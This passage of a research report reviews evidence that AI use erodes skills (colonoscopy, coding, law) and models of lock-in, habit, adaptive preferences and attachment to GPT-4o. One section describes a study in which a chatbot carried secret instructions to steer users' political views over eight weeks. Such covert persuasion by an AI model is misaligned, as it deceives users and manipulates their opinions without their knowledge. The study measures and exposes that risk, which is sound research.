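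Stronger students gained more. A hint is useful only to someone who knows enough to take the next step. The researchers estimate that a student who started one standard deviation above average would have gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while one who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06.

### Two studies of colonoscopy

Experienced doctors are a better test of whether people lose skills they already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.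 They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards.

Missed adenomas can become cancers, so a real loss of this size would be serious. But the patients had also changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, who are more likely to have them. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but other differences between the patients may have remained too. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking for adenomas.

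With the software switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. They may have become less careful in general, with the software only partly compensating, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) rates the Polish result as an early signal that doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

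*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with similar software. The study measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 millimetres or more.

| Patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
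|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After it was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than before the software was introduced.

The timing of the tests may explain the disagreement. The Polish study measured doctors on days without AI during a period when they still used it on other days. They may have relaxed because they were used to having help, or done worse without the prompts that had shown them where to look. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the last measurement, so they had time to readjust. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be real but disappear after the software is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had changed their habits more than they had lost a skill.

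The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied on AI less, and so kept practising as before. It did not help them find more polyps, and the researchers think some may have disliked or distrusted it. The Norwegian study also did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would have missed any decline in finding them. A decline limited to these small polyps would fit with the Polish doctors finding as many advanced adenomas as before.

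The less experienced Norwegian doctors were also still learning. On average, they performed the procedures in the last phase about two years after joining the study, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some harm caused by the AI. Three of them performed 25 or fewer procedures in that phase.

The studies may not disagree. Allowing for chance, the Polish figures are consistent with a loss of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. By the same standard, the figures for experienced Norwegian doctors are consistent with anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 2. A true loss of 2 to 5 points would fit both, although the studies counted different things. Neither study followed similar doctors who never used AI, the comparison that would best separate the software's effect from other changes.

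### Minutes, months and years

There is fairly strong evidence that using AI for minutes makes people do worse without it shortly afterward. Randomized experiments on fractions, reading and programming all found this. But the researchers tested people within the hour, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

Over weeks and months, the results are mixed. The Turkish students who could get answers from ChatGPT did worse in their exam, while the classes in Sierra Leone did better. Autor and colleagues gave a random group of patent lawyers AI for drafting and tested them again three months later. According to The Signal, a newsletter, the study included 133 lawyers from 11 firms, and those who had used AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the control group on a task done without it. Yao notes that only the senior lawyers did better on average. The juniors'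 work was more often good than the control group's, but also more often poor, perhaps because AI helped some of them learn and kept others from learning.

Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports another benefit, from a trial at the University of Minnesota. Law students who used AI early in a project later did better than other students at a stage when neither group had it. They may have learned more, or just had better work to build on. In a call centre that Yao mentions, staff who had been using an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before it was introduced, presumably because they had picked up some of its suggestions. So months of use don't always weaken unaided skill and sometimes improve it, particularly when people already know the work or have to keep thinking about it.

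No randomized trials have tested the effects of years of use, and the other evidence is hard to interpret. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after the software was introduced. But doctors can improve a good deal in three years for other reasons, which could hide any loss of skill from using the software.

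Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After the release of ChatGPT, users with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly more slowly, losing about 6 percent of the average gain in rating. This slowdown was not clear among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among those who reached one of these contests after AI tools became common, users who shifted more towards the signs of AI use tended to get somewhat better results. Yao argues that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to practise more. But programmers who are getting better will also solve more problems at the first attempt, so the signs may partly reflect skill.

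A trial that settled the question would have to keep a comparison group from using AI for several years, which would probably be difficult, since Shen and Tamkin struggled to do so for an hour.

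## How lost skill can make adoption hard to reverse

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models what would happen if years of reliance on AI did weaken people's unaided skill. Each person in the model can work alone or with AI. In the basic version, people who rely on AI lose the skill they need to work alone, so they do worse when they work without it. The AI itself does not improve as it spreads, unlike the technologies in Arthur's model.

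### Working alone or with AI

Everyone in the model does the same task. Someone who works alone earns an amount equal to their skill, *s*, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 1 (an expert). Someone who works with AI earns *b*, whatever their skill. If *b* is 0.6, a person with a skill of 0.4 earns more with AI, and an expert earns less.

One unit of time is the average interval between occasions when a person reconsiders how to work. At the default settings, practice closes about 18 percent of the gap between a person's skill and the maximum of 1 in each unit, while relying on AI removes about 18 percent of their remaining skill. After five units, a complete beginner who works without AI has reached 0.63, and an expert who uses AI has fallen to 0.37.

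When people reconsider, they look at one other person at random. If that person works the other way, they copy them with probability

½ + 0.4 × (the other person's earnings − their own)

When *b* is 0.6, an expert who compares earnings with an AI user switches 34 percent of the time, and an AI user who compares earnings with an expert switches 66 percent of the time. Neither works out what they would earn after switching, so an AI user who copies an expert may start out earning almost nothing.

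### Two thresholds

Suppose everyone is an expert and one person tries AI. The others earn 1 and this person earns *b*. Since people are more likely to copy someone who earns more than they do, AI spreads only if *b* is above 1.

Now suppose everyone has relied on AI for so long that nobody has any skill, and one person stops using it. Lambiotte calls this person a holdout. The holdout earns nothing at first and more with practice, but may copy an AI user and go back to AI at any time. Working without AI will spread only if each holdout, before going back, persuades on average more than one AI user to stop too.

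A holdout with skill *s* goes back to AI at a rate of ½ + 0.4(*b* − *s*), and AI users copy them at a rate of ½ + 0.4(*s* − *b*). The two rates are equal when *s* equals *b*. So holdouts persuade more than one person each only if their skill, averaged over the time they hold out, is higher than *b*.

That average is low because holdouts don't last long. If *b* is 0.6, Lambiotte's formulas imply that a holdout lasts about 1.6 units of time, has an average skill of 0.26 and persuades 0.57 people. A hundred holdouts would persuade 57, who would persuade 33, and working alone would die out again. With a lower *b*, AI is less tempting, so holdouts last longer and learn more. When *b* is about 0.32, each holdout persuades one other person on average, and below that, working alone can spread. Lambiotte also simulated 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users, and their chance of winning most people over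 disappeared at a *b* somewhere between 0.30 and 0.34.

Experts therefore adopt AI only if *b* rises above 1, but a population that relies on AI goes back to working without it only if *b* falls below about 0.32. If people kept their skill, both thresholds would be 1.

Between the two thresholds the population is bistable, meaning that everyone working alone and everyone using AI are both stable states under the same conditions. It also shows hysteresis, which means that restoring the old conditions does not restore the old state. For example, if *b* rose above 1 for long enough and then fell to 0.9, the experts would not come back.

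### A temporary advantage

In this basic version nobody ever tries something new, so Lambiotte had people choose a way of working at random 2 percent of the times they reconsider. This narrows the bistable range to between 0.48 and 0.82, because some people keep trying the less common way.

Suppose *b* is 0.6 and nearly everyone works alone. Then *b* jumps to 1.2, perhaps because a company cuts its prices, and later returns to 0.6. Lambiotte ran 20 simulations for each length of the rise. When the rise lasted 15 units of time, the population always went back to working alone. At 16 units it stayed with AI in 30 percent of the simulations, and at 17 units in all of them. If people reconsider about once a week, the critical length is roughly four months.

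People who stay with AI end up earning 0.6 each, although most of them used to earn close to 1. A seller could cause this deliberately by charging a low introductory price until customers have lost the skill they would need to leave.

A similar gap appears when *b* changes gradually. When *b* rose very slowly from 0.1 to 1.2 and then fell back, most people were using AI once *b* passed 0.86, and most kept using it until *b* fell to 0.45.

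### Relearning and erosion

Lambiotte then let people lose skill and relearn it at different speeds. The threshold for return depends on how fast a holdout can relearn. If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.49, so AI doesn't have to become nearly as bad before they leave. The speed of erosion doesn't affect this threshold, because by then people have no skill left to lose.

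Erosion decides how easily a population tips towards AI in the first place. These are the results when *b* is 0.6:

| Speed of erosion | Share of AI users needed to tip the population | How long a rise to 1.2 must last |
|---|---|---|
| Half as fast as relearning | 71% | 21 units |
| As fast as relearning | 59% | 16 units |
| Twice as fast as relearning | 48% | 13 units |

(The shares come from the version without exploration and assume that people's skills have had time to adjust to the way they work.)

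A population could therefore become dependent on a tool slowly and still be unable to give it up, if the skill takes long enough to rebuild. Most of the experiments in the previous section measured how much skill people lost or failed to gain. Few measured how long people take to regain a skill, which matters more for whether they could go back to working without the tool. Training would speed up relearning, and a tool that keeps its users practising would slow the loss of skill.

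The share of AI users and the average level of skill aren't enough to predict whether people will keep using AI. In a population of 1,000, for example, 700 people might use AI and 600 might be experts, with the rest having no skill. Lambiotte's results imply that if the experts are all 300 non-users and 300 of the AI users, the population will return to working without AI, but if they are 75 non-users and 525 AI users, everyone will end up using it. Experts who work without AI earn well and attract imitators, while those who use it earn the same as any other user and are losing their skill. In this example, a given amount of skill contributes about three times as much to a return to working without AI when non-users have it as when AI users do.

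### When everyone's work looks alike

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) independently built a very similar model a month earlier, in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*. In their model, AI-assisted work loses value as more people use similar tools, because the results resemble each other. An AI user earns *b* − *cx*, where *x* is the share of people who use AI and *c* is the value lost when everyone uses it. With *b* at 0.6 and *c* at 0.25, the first person to use AI earns 0.6, but each person earns only 0.35 when everyone uses it.

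This loss of originality works against lock-in. As AI spreads, declining skill reduces the reward for working alone, but crowding also reduces the reward for using AI. In Lambiotte's model without exploration, crowding raises the threshold for return by *c*. If *c* were 0.3, the threshold would be 0.62 instead of 0.32, and a population that relied on AI would go back to working alone if *b* fell to 0.6.

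More varied AI output would weaken this effect and so make adoption harder to reverse. When Frigerio and colleagues reduced *c* from 0.25 to 0.10, the threshold for return fell from 0.79 to 0.65. The threshold for adoption fell only from 0.96 to 0.95, because crowding makes little difference while few people use AI. They don't conclude that AI output should be more uniform, since variety may be valuable in itself. The effect also depends on whether anyone pays for originality, so it might matter a great deal for advertising slogans but hardly at all for tax returns.

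Frigerio and colleagues also found that lock-in is weaker when people stick to one way of working. If everyone had the population's average skill, the bistable range would be 0.33 to 0.92. When each person has their own skill and sticks to one way of working long enough for that skill to adjust, the range shrinks to 0.79 to 0.96. People who keep working alone stay good at it even as the average falls, so others still have a reason to copy them. But the population may then split into experts and people with almost no skill.

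### Testing the assumptions

Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so its thresholds are only illustrative. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, estimated how fast real skills fade by fitting a curve to a review of 53 studies. The half-life was about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. If people reconsider once a week, Lambiotte's default gives a half-life of about 24 days, which is too short for either kind of skill. The default would fit cognitive skills if people reconsidered every two weeks, but the critical length of the temporary rise would then be about eight months.

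How much skill people lose may matter more than how fast they lose it. In Lambiotte's model, AI users eventually lose all their skill. Frigerio and colleagues let users keep some. With the settings that give the narrower range above, their formula implies that bistability disappears if AI users keep about half of an expert's skill. When the Polish doctors in the previous section worked without AI, they still found adenomas in nearly 80 percent as many patients as before they started using it. The comparison is rough because they had used the software for three months and still worked without it on some days. But it suggests that this kind of lock-in is more likely for skills that people lose almost completely or never learn.

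The assumption that AI output doesn't depend on the user's skill is doubtful for many jobs. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that experienced people get so much from AI because they know what to ask and where a confident answer is likely to be wrong. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) divides AI's contribution into a part that is the same for every user and a part that grows with the user's skill. The first part is large when AI drafts reports from a template, and the second is large when AI helps a veteran consultant advise a client on strategy.

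Lambiotte tested this by letting AI users benefit more if they had more skill. In a version with crowding and exploration, the bistable range was 0.24 wide when skill added nothing to the benefit of using AI, and 0.05 wide when it added 0.4 for an expert. Lock-in weakens because losing the skill also makes AI less useful.

The result depends even more on the assumption that people copy others without planning ahead. When *b* is 0.6, a person with no skill who worked alone would overtake the AI users after 4.6 units of time. That person would make up the lost earnings after about 11 units and then earn up to 0.4 more per unit than the AI users. The average person who tries working alone gives up after 1.6 units. If the units are weeks, anyone who could wait three months would do better to stop using AI, so the population is stuck mainly because people give up too soon.

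Waiting would be harder if relearning were slower at the start. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, assume that people need some skill to gain more, so someone with almost none relearns very slowly. At the same basic rate of learning, going from no skill to 0.6 would take about 25 units of time instead of 4.6. But Krakauer cites a theory of memory in which unused knowledge becomes hard to retrieve but stays stored. If that is right, people who once had a skill may recover it quickly, and the slow start would apply mostly to those who never had it.

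In Caosun and Aral's model, a decision-maker who knows exactly how AI will affect a worker's skill may still adopt it, because the gains come before the losses. Suppose a worker produces 1 unit of output without AI, and the tool adds as much to a novice's output as to an expert's. With typical values in the model's formulas, a planner who discounts the future at 10 percent a year would have the worker use AI for an eighth of the work. Output would rise to 1.11 at first, then settle at 0.98. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the same model to a manager with a three-year horizon and a discount rate of 33 percent. In this example, that manager would choose AI for about a quarter of the work, and output would start at 1.19 and settle at 0.93.

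People can also become locked into relying on a tool without copying anyone. Krakauer models one person whose reliance on a tool grows when it is available and their skill has declined. In his model, a well-trained user loses the skill once availability passes 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and regains it only when availability falls below 0.38. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a similar result for a learner who delegates more work whenever AI does it better. Depending on where they start, the learner ends up either highly skilled and working alone or unskilled and delegating everything. A more capable AI makes the second outcome more likely.

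### If AI stays better than any expert

If *b* rises above 1 and stays there, everyone adopts AI and earns more than an expert would. In the model, keeping the AI is then not a mistake. People would keep it even if they could get their old skill back for free, so by the first section's test it is popular but not locked in. Lost skill can still be a problem if the AI fails, if its supplier withdraws it, or if somebody has to check its work.

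*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) distinguishes an AI's capability, meaning how good its output is when it works, from its reliability, meaning how often it works. Waymo's driverless cars, for example, crash less often than human drivers but call a human specialist when a road is ambiguous. Suppose an expert without AI earns 1, while an AI earns its user 1.1 when it works but fails 5 percent of the time. A user with no skill earns nothing during failures and averages about 1.05, still more than the expert without AI. A user who has kept an expert's skill averages about 1.10. The unskilled user would do worse than the expert without AI only if the failure rate exceeded about 9 percent.

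For routine work, a tool's failures are a reason for people to keep some skill, but seldom a reason to refuse the tool. Its average performance is a poor guide if the failures include emergencies, as in the industrial plants Bainbridge described. Occasional failures also give people practice. In Park and colleagues' simulations, periodic AI failures left people with 2.7 times as much capability.

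A supplier can also make its AI worse or more expensive without losing its users. In Lambiotte's basic model, if *b* fell from 1.1 to 0.5, people without skill would keep using the AI, even though experts would never have adopted it at 0.5. If the supplier closed down, these users would earn nothing at first and take about 3.5 units of time to regain half of an expert's skill, or considerably longer if relearning starts as slowly as Park and colleagues assume.

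People need skill to check an AI's work even if the AI is always available. Singh and colleagues report that AI now generates about three-quarters of new code at Google and that engineers approve it. Lambiotte's *b* stays the same as users lose skill. But if *b* depends partly on people catching the AI's mistakes, it will fall as they lose that ability, and an AI that was better than any expert when they adopted it may not stay better.

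## How use changes what people want

People in Lambiotte's model lose their skills but still want the same thing, to earn more. What real users want may also change, in at least four ways. Habit makes people want more of something because they have already had a lot of it. Adaptation leads them to want what they can get. Attachment makes them want one particular thing rather than a substitute that works just as well. When a group's norms change, its members may start to want whatever the group now treats as normal.

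These changes often overlap. Someone who checks their phone in bed may do it out of habit or because their friends expect a quick reply. But some are much easier to notice and reverse than others, so it helps to separate them.

### How a habit grows

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, proposed a model of habit that many economists have since built on. How much a person wants something today depends on how much of it they have used before. Past use adds to a stock, *S*, which also fades over time:

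change in S = c − δS

Here *c* is how much the person uses now, and *δ* is the share of the stock that fades in each period. Something is addictive for a person if using more of it now leads them to use more later. This happens only if past use raises the value of a little more use today by enough to outweigh the future harm the person takes into account. People who care little about the future are therefore more easily addicted to harmful things. The definition also covers beneficial addictions, and Becker and Murphy give jogging and religion as examples.

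Suppose someone plays a game on their phone, and their stock of past play, *S*, fades by 10 percent a month. They want to play for 0.2*S* − 10 hours a month. With a stock of 100, they play for 10 hours, which replaces the 10 that fade, so their stock and their playing time stay the same. With a stock of 90, they play for 8 hours while 9 fade. The stock shrinks, they lose interest a little faster each month, and they stop after about a year and a half.

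Now suppose they break a leg in the first month and play for 30 hours instead of 8. Their stock rises to 111. Once the leg has healed, they want to play for about 12 hours a month, which is more than the 11 that fade, so the habit keeps growing. This is hysteresis again, since the old conditions have returned but the old wants have not. Becker and Murphy thought that temporary events could "hook" people in this way, and mention peer pressure in adolescence and the stress of fighting in Vietnam. (Most American soldiers who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam gave them up after going home, but many did not.)

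Becker and Murphy did not call this a change in preferences, because in their model only the stock changes. The player keeps the same underlying preferences, foresees how the habit will develop, and follows one consistent plan. The dispute is partly about words, because someone who used to want 8 hours of a game and now wants 12 has a new preference in the ordinary sense.

The claim that people plan ahead is easier to test. If it is true, people who know an addictive product will soon become more expensive should cut down before the price rises, so that they have a smaller habit to pay for. Becker and Murphy cited evidence that many smokers do think ahead. One study estimated that health warnings had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34 percent within 11 years of the US Surgeon General's 1964 report.

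### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested for both habit and planning in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A random quarter of them were offered $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. The researchers announced this bonus three weeks before it began.

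| Period | Daily use in the bonus group, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Three weeks between the announcement and the bonus | Little or no difference |
| Three weeks of the bonus | 56 minutes less |
| Next three weeks | 19 minutes less |
| Three weeks after that | 12 minutes less |

People still used the apps less after the payments ended, as one would expect if use is habit-forming. But most of the effect soon disappeared. If the typical participant had been near an unstable point, like the player with the broken leg, three weeks of lower use would have led them to use the apps even less.

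Participants predicted quite accurately how much less they would use the apps after the bonus ended, so they understood that they had a habit. But they hardly acted on this knowledge. If they had planned ahead, as Becker and Murphy assumed people do, they would have started cutting down when they heard about the bonus, because a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. Their actual response was only 12 percent of what the study's model predicted for people who plan ahead in this way.

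Allcott and colleagues also let a random 60 percent of participants set daily time limits on their own apps. This was optional, but 78 percent of them set limits that restricted their use and kept doing so until the experiment ended. Access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. Someone who expected to use their phone only as much as they thought best would have no reason to pay for limits.

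From these results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems caused 31 percent of the use they measured, or 48 minutes a day. Here, a person has a self-control problem if they use an app for longer than they would have chosen in advance. The estimate is higher than 22 minutes because the researchers' model includes the long-run effect of extra use today increasing the desire for more tomorrow.

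The 31 percent estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade, and it comes from volunteers whom the researchers had guided through setting limits. The effect also varies widely between people. A later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), reports that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. It adds that a habit is not necessarily harmful in itself, and that people can use a product too much and still benefit from it overall.

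About 40 percent of participants wanted to reduce their phone use by more than a fifth. Habit had made them use their phones more, but they had not come to think this was a good idea, so they could still recognize the problem and look for help.

### Wanting what is available

People are less likely to notice when their wants adapt to what they can have. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster, a Norwegian philosopher and social scientist, called such wants adaptive preferences in 1983. As *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, he thought people form them unconsciously, because it is painful to want something they can't have. The fox therefore differs from a Stoic or a Buddhist, who deliberately tries to want less.

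Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and prefers the city has learned something about themselves, and will probably still prefer the city after moving to the country. Someone who always comes to prefer whichever one they live in has adapted.

Adaptation can make a locked-in technology look popular. Suppose a city closes its tram lines, and people who used to enjoy riding trams gradually decide that they were slow and draughty. Twenty years later, hardly anyone surveyed wants them back. People have only stopped wanting what they can't have, but planners might conclude that residents prefer cars. If Elster was right, some residents would want trams again once the city offered them, so this kind of preference change may be easier to reverse than planners would expect from the survey.

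But some people may dislike trams for good reasons, and a survey can't easily tell them apart from the fox. Nor is it always irrational to adapt. A person who can't become a pilot and comes to love gardening may be better off for it, and some philosophers think that many adaptive preferences are perfectly reasonable. (Whether they should count when people judge a technology is a separate question.)

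In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described a related process that he called reverse adaptation. People normally choose tools to suit their goals, but here they adjust their goals to suit the tools they have. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier. The device can count steps but can't measure health, and a year later their goal is to reach 10,000 steps a day. They walk round the kitchen at eleven at night to reach it, although they are tired and would be healthier in bed.

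Unlike the fox, which gives up a goal it cannot reach, the walker adopts a goal because it is within reach. Winner was mostly concerned with large organizations. An agency that has built expensive equipment may look for a new mission to justify keeping it, and may encourage the public to want whatever the agency can supply. He also thought that speed, efficiency and precise measurement, which are sensible standards for machines, had spread into parts of life where people would once have considered them inappropriate. His evidence was historical and philosophical, so it shows that such changes can happen but not how common they are.

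### Attachment to an AI model

GPT-4o was the default AI model in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others described it as a friend. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said three days later that the company would bring GPT-4o back. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies.

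The dispute continued after OpenAI restored the model. In September, the company confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It had since tried to make its newer models warmer and let users choose a friendly style. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

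ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.1 percent of them would be 700,000 people. After August, only paying customers could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it themselves, so the share was probably higher among people who had the choice. Still, most people who had used GPT-4o when it was the default had evidently stopped using it by then, and many of them may never have been attached to it.

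Two studies examined what the protesters wrote. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) over nine days in August 2025. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment, describing GPT-4o as a companion or a source of comfort. About 13 percent expressed practical dependence, for example because the writer used the model in a creative business. Six percent expressed both.

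Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, covering August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 percent its style or the quality of its answers, 29 percent users' rights, and 28 percent the lack of an adequate substitute. A post could count towards two reasons. Wu used the AI model GPT-4o mini to classify the posts and checked only the classification of reasons, on a sample of 200 posts.

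Attachment can make a technology harder to replace. Drivers gave up leaded petrol without much regret because they cared about the car, not the additive. But one protester in Lai's study had named the chatbot and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Even a more capable model would not have been an acceptable replacement for that person. Such attachment may explain why only 2 percent of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives.

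### What the posts can't show

Suppose someone writes that no other model understands them. Months of conversation with GPT-4o may have given them a new want, for that model in particular. Or they may always have wanted a patient listener, found one in GPT-4o, and lost it when OpenAI withdrew the model. In that case their wants have not changed, and they are complaining about the loss of a good product. The post could be the same in both cases, so researchers would need to know what the person wanted before using GPT-4o, and neither study had that information.

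Some of the protest may also have been about how OpenAI removed the model. Lai found that 52 percent of posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. This evidence is weak because only 31 posts used such words, but people often object to losing a choice even when they don't much like what they lost.

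The posts can't show how common attachment was, either. The people who wrote them chose to join a protest, and they may have exaggerated their grief to attract attention. The accounts in Wu's study averaged about ten posts each. People who missed GPT-4o for a day and then forgot about it would hardly appear.

A better study would randomly assign new users to a warm chatbot or a more neutral one, ask them what they want at the start and again after several months, and then take the chatbot away to see whether any new wants fade. Such research is rare. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found only ten on threats to users' thinking or mental health, a category that includes addiction and lost skills.

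### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

If people trust a chatbot they are used to, its maker might use that trust to change their opinions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave participants four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

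The covert version moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could easily be due to chance. The effect on a scale that combined three questions was also very small, though probably not zero. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

One reason for the difference is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert version had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40 percent still never saw a mention. Even when the chatbot raised the subject, its remarks were short and had little effect. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings to bring it up had more than twice as many conversations in which the chatbot tried to persuade them as people with the fewest openings, but they were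 no more persuaded.

Participants who used the covert version were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might persuade more people, but the company would also be easier to catch.

The 21 points may overstate the lasting effect of an open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured it right afterwards. Earlier in the experiment, they had the chatbot present a favourable view of social media to people they had paid to discuss it. About 60 percent of the effect on those people remained after three weeks.

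This is good evidence that a few hidden remarks do little to change political opinions over two months, but it does not show that using a chatbot does not change what people want. Both groups used one for about three months, so if use itself had created a habit or an attachment, it would have done so in both, and comparing them would not have revealed it. An opinion about basic income also depends partly on beliefs about what the policy would do, so a change in that opinion is not necessarily a change in what people value.

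### When a group's norms change

Researchers such as Tsjalling Swierstra, John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra study how technology changes moral norms. A new technology can weaken a rule by reducing the risk that led people to follow it. The contraceptive pill, which went on sale in the United States in 1960, is a standard example. It greatly reduced the risk of pregnancy, and over the next few decades Americans became much more accepting of sex before marriage.

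In 1996 the economists George Akerlof, Janet Yellen and Michael Katz examined a related norm. Americans had generally expected a man to marry a woman if he made her pregnant, so a woman could ask for a promise of marriage, openly or not, before having sex. Once the pill and legal abortion were widely available, women willing to use them had less need for this promise. Other women then found it harder to insist on one, because men could more easily find partners who didn't ask, and the expectation weakened for everyone.

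This harmed non-users, because women who rejected the new methods lost an earlier protection. Many other women gained a great deal from being able to decide when to have children, so the example doesn't show that the pill was harmful overall.

Akerlof and colleagues estimated that, between the late 1960s and the late 1980s, the decline in these marriages accounted for about three-quarters of the increase in the share of white first-born children whose parents were unmarried, and about three-fifths of the increase for Black children. The contribution of contraception and abortion to the decline is harder to establish, because women's wages and attitudes to single mothers were changing at the same time, and either could have weakened the old expectation.

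The three economists doubted that taking away the new methods would bring back the old norm. Couples would still have sex before marriage, but men would no longer feel obliged to marry if a pregnancy followed, so even more children might be born outside marriage. A woman in 1985 who preferred the old expectation could not restore it by changing her own behaviour, whereas a phone user who regrets a habit can set a time limit.

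## Which preferences should judge a technology that changes preferences

Suppose that people who have never used a device would refuse it if they knew what it would do to them, and that people who have used it for a year would refuse to give it up. Both groups know the facts, but they disagree because the device has changed what its users want. The result of a vote on the device would therefore depend on whether it was held before or after people adopted it.

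### A patient with two states of mind

A Dutch medical case shows the problem starkly. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. Three years later, the stimulation that allowed him to move was also making him manic. He had delusions of grandeur, behaved chaotically, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulator, his insight and judgement returned, but his other symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. They found no setting that avoided both problems.

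He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and do everyday tasks. He decided with the stimulation off, when the doctors considered him competent, and he chose to have it on. In line with his wishes, they had him legally committed to a chronic psychiatric ward.

The philosopher Walter Glannon, in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, points out that the man used his autonomy to make a choice that took it away. The choice resembles an advance directive, in which someone says how doctors should treat them if they develop dementia. But this patient lost his competence at once, and he could get it back whenever the stimulator was turned off. Glannon therefore thinks the doctors should have offered to turn it off from time to time and ask him again. If he competently refused these reviews, they would have to respect that too.

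The doctors didn't have to choose between the man's two sets of preferences, because he was competent in only one of his two states. Most user-changing technologies leave their users as competent as before, so his case doesn't help with them. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, considers a closer parallel, in which an implant changes a patient's personality but leaves them competent. Before surgery, the patient asked doctors to remove the implant if this happened, but now wants to keep it. Richter thinks removing it would be far too intrusive.

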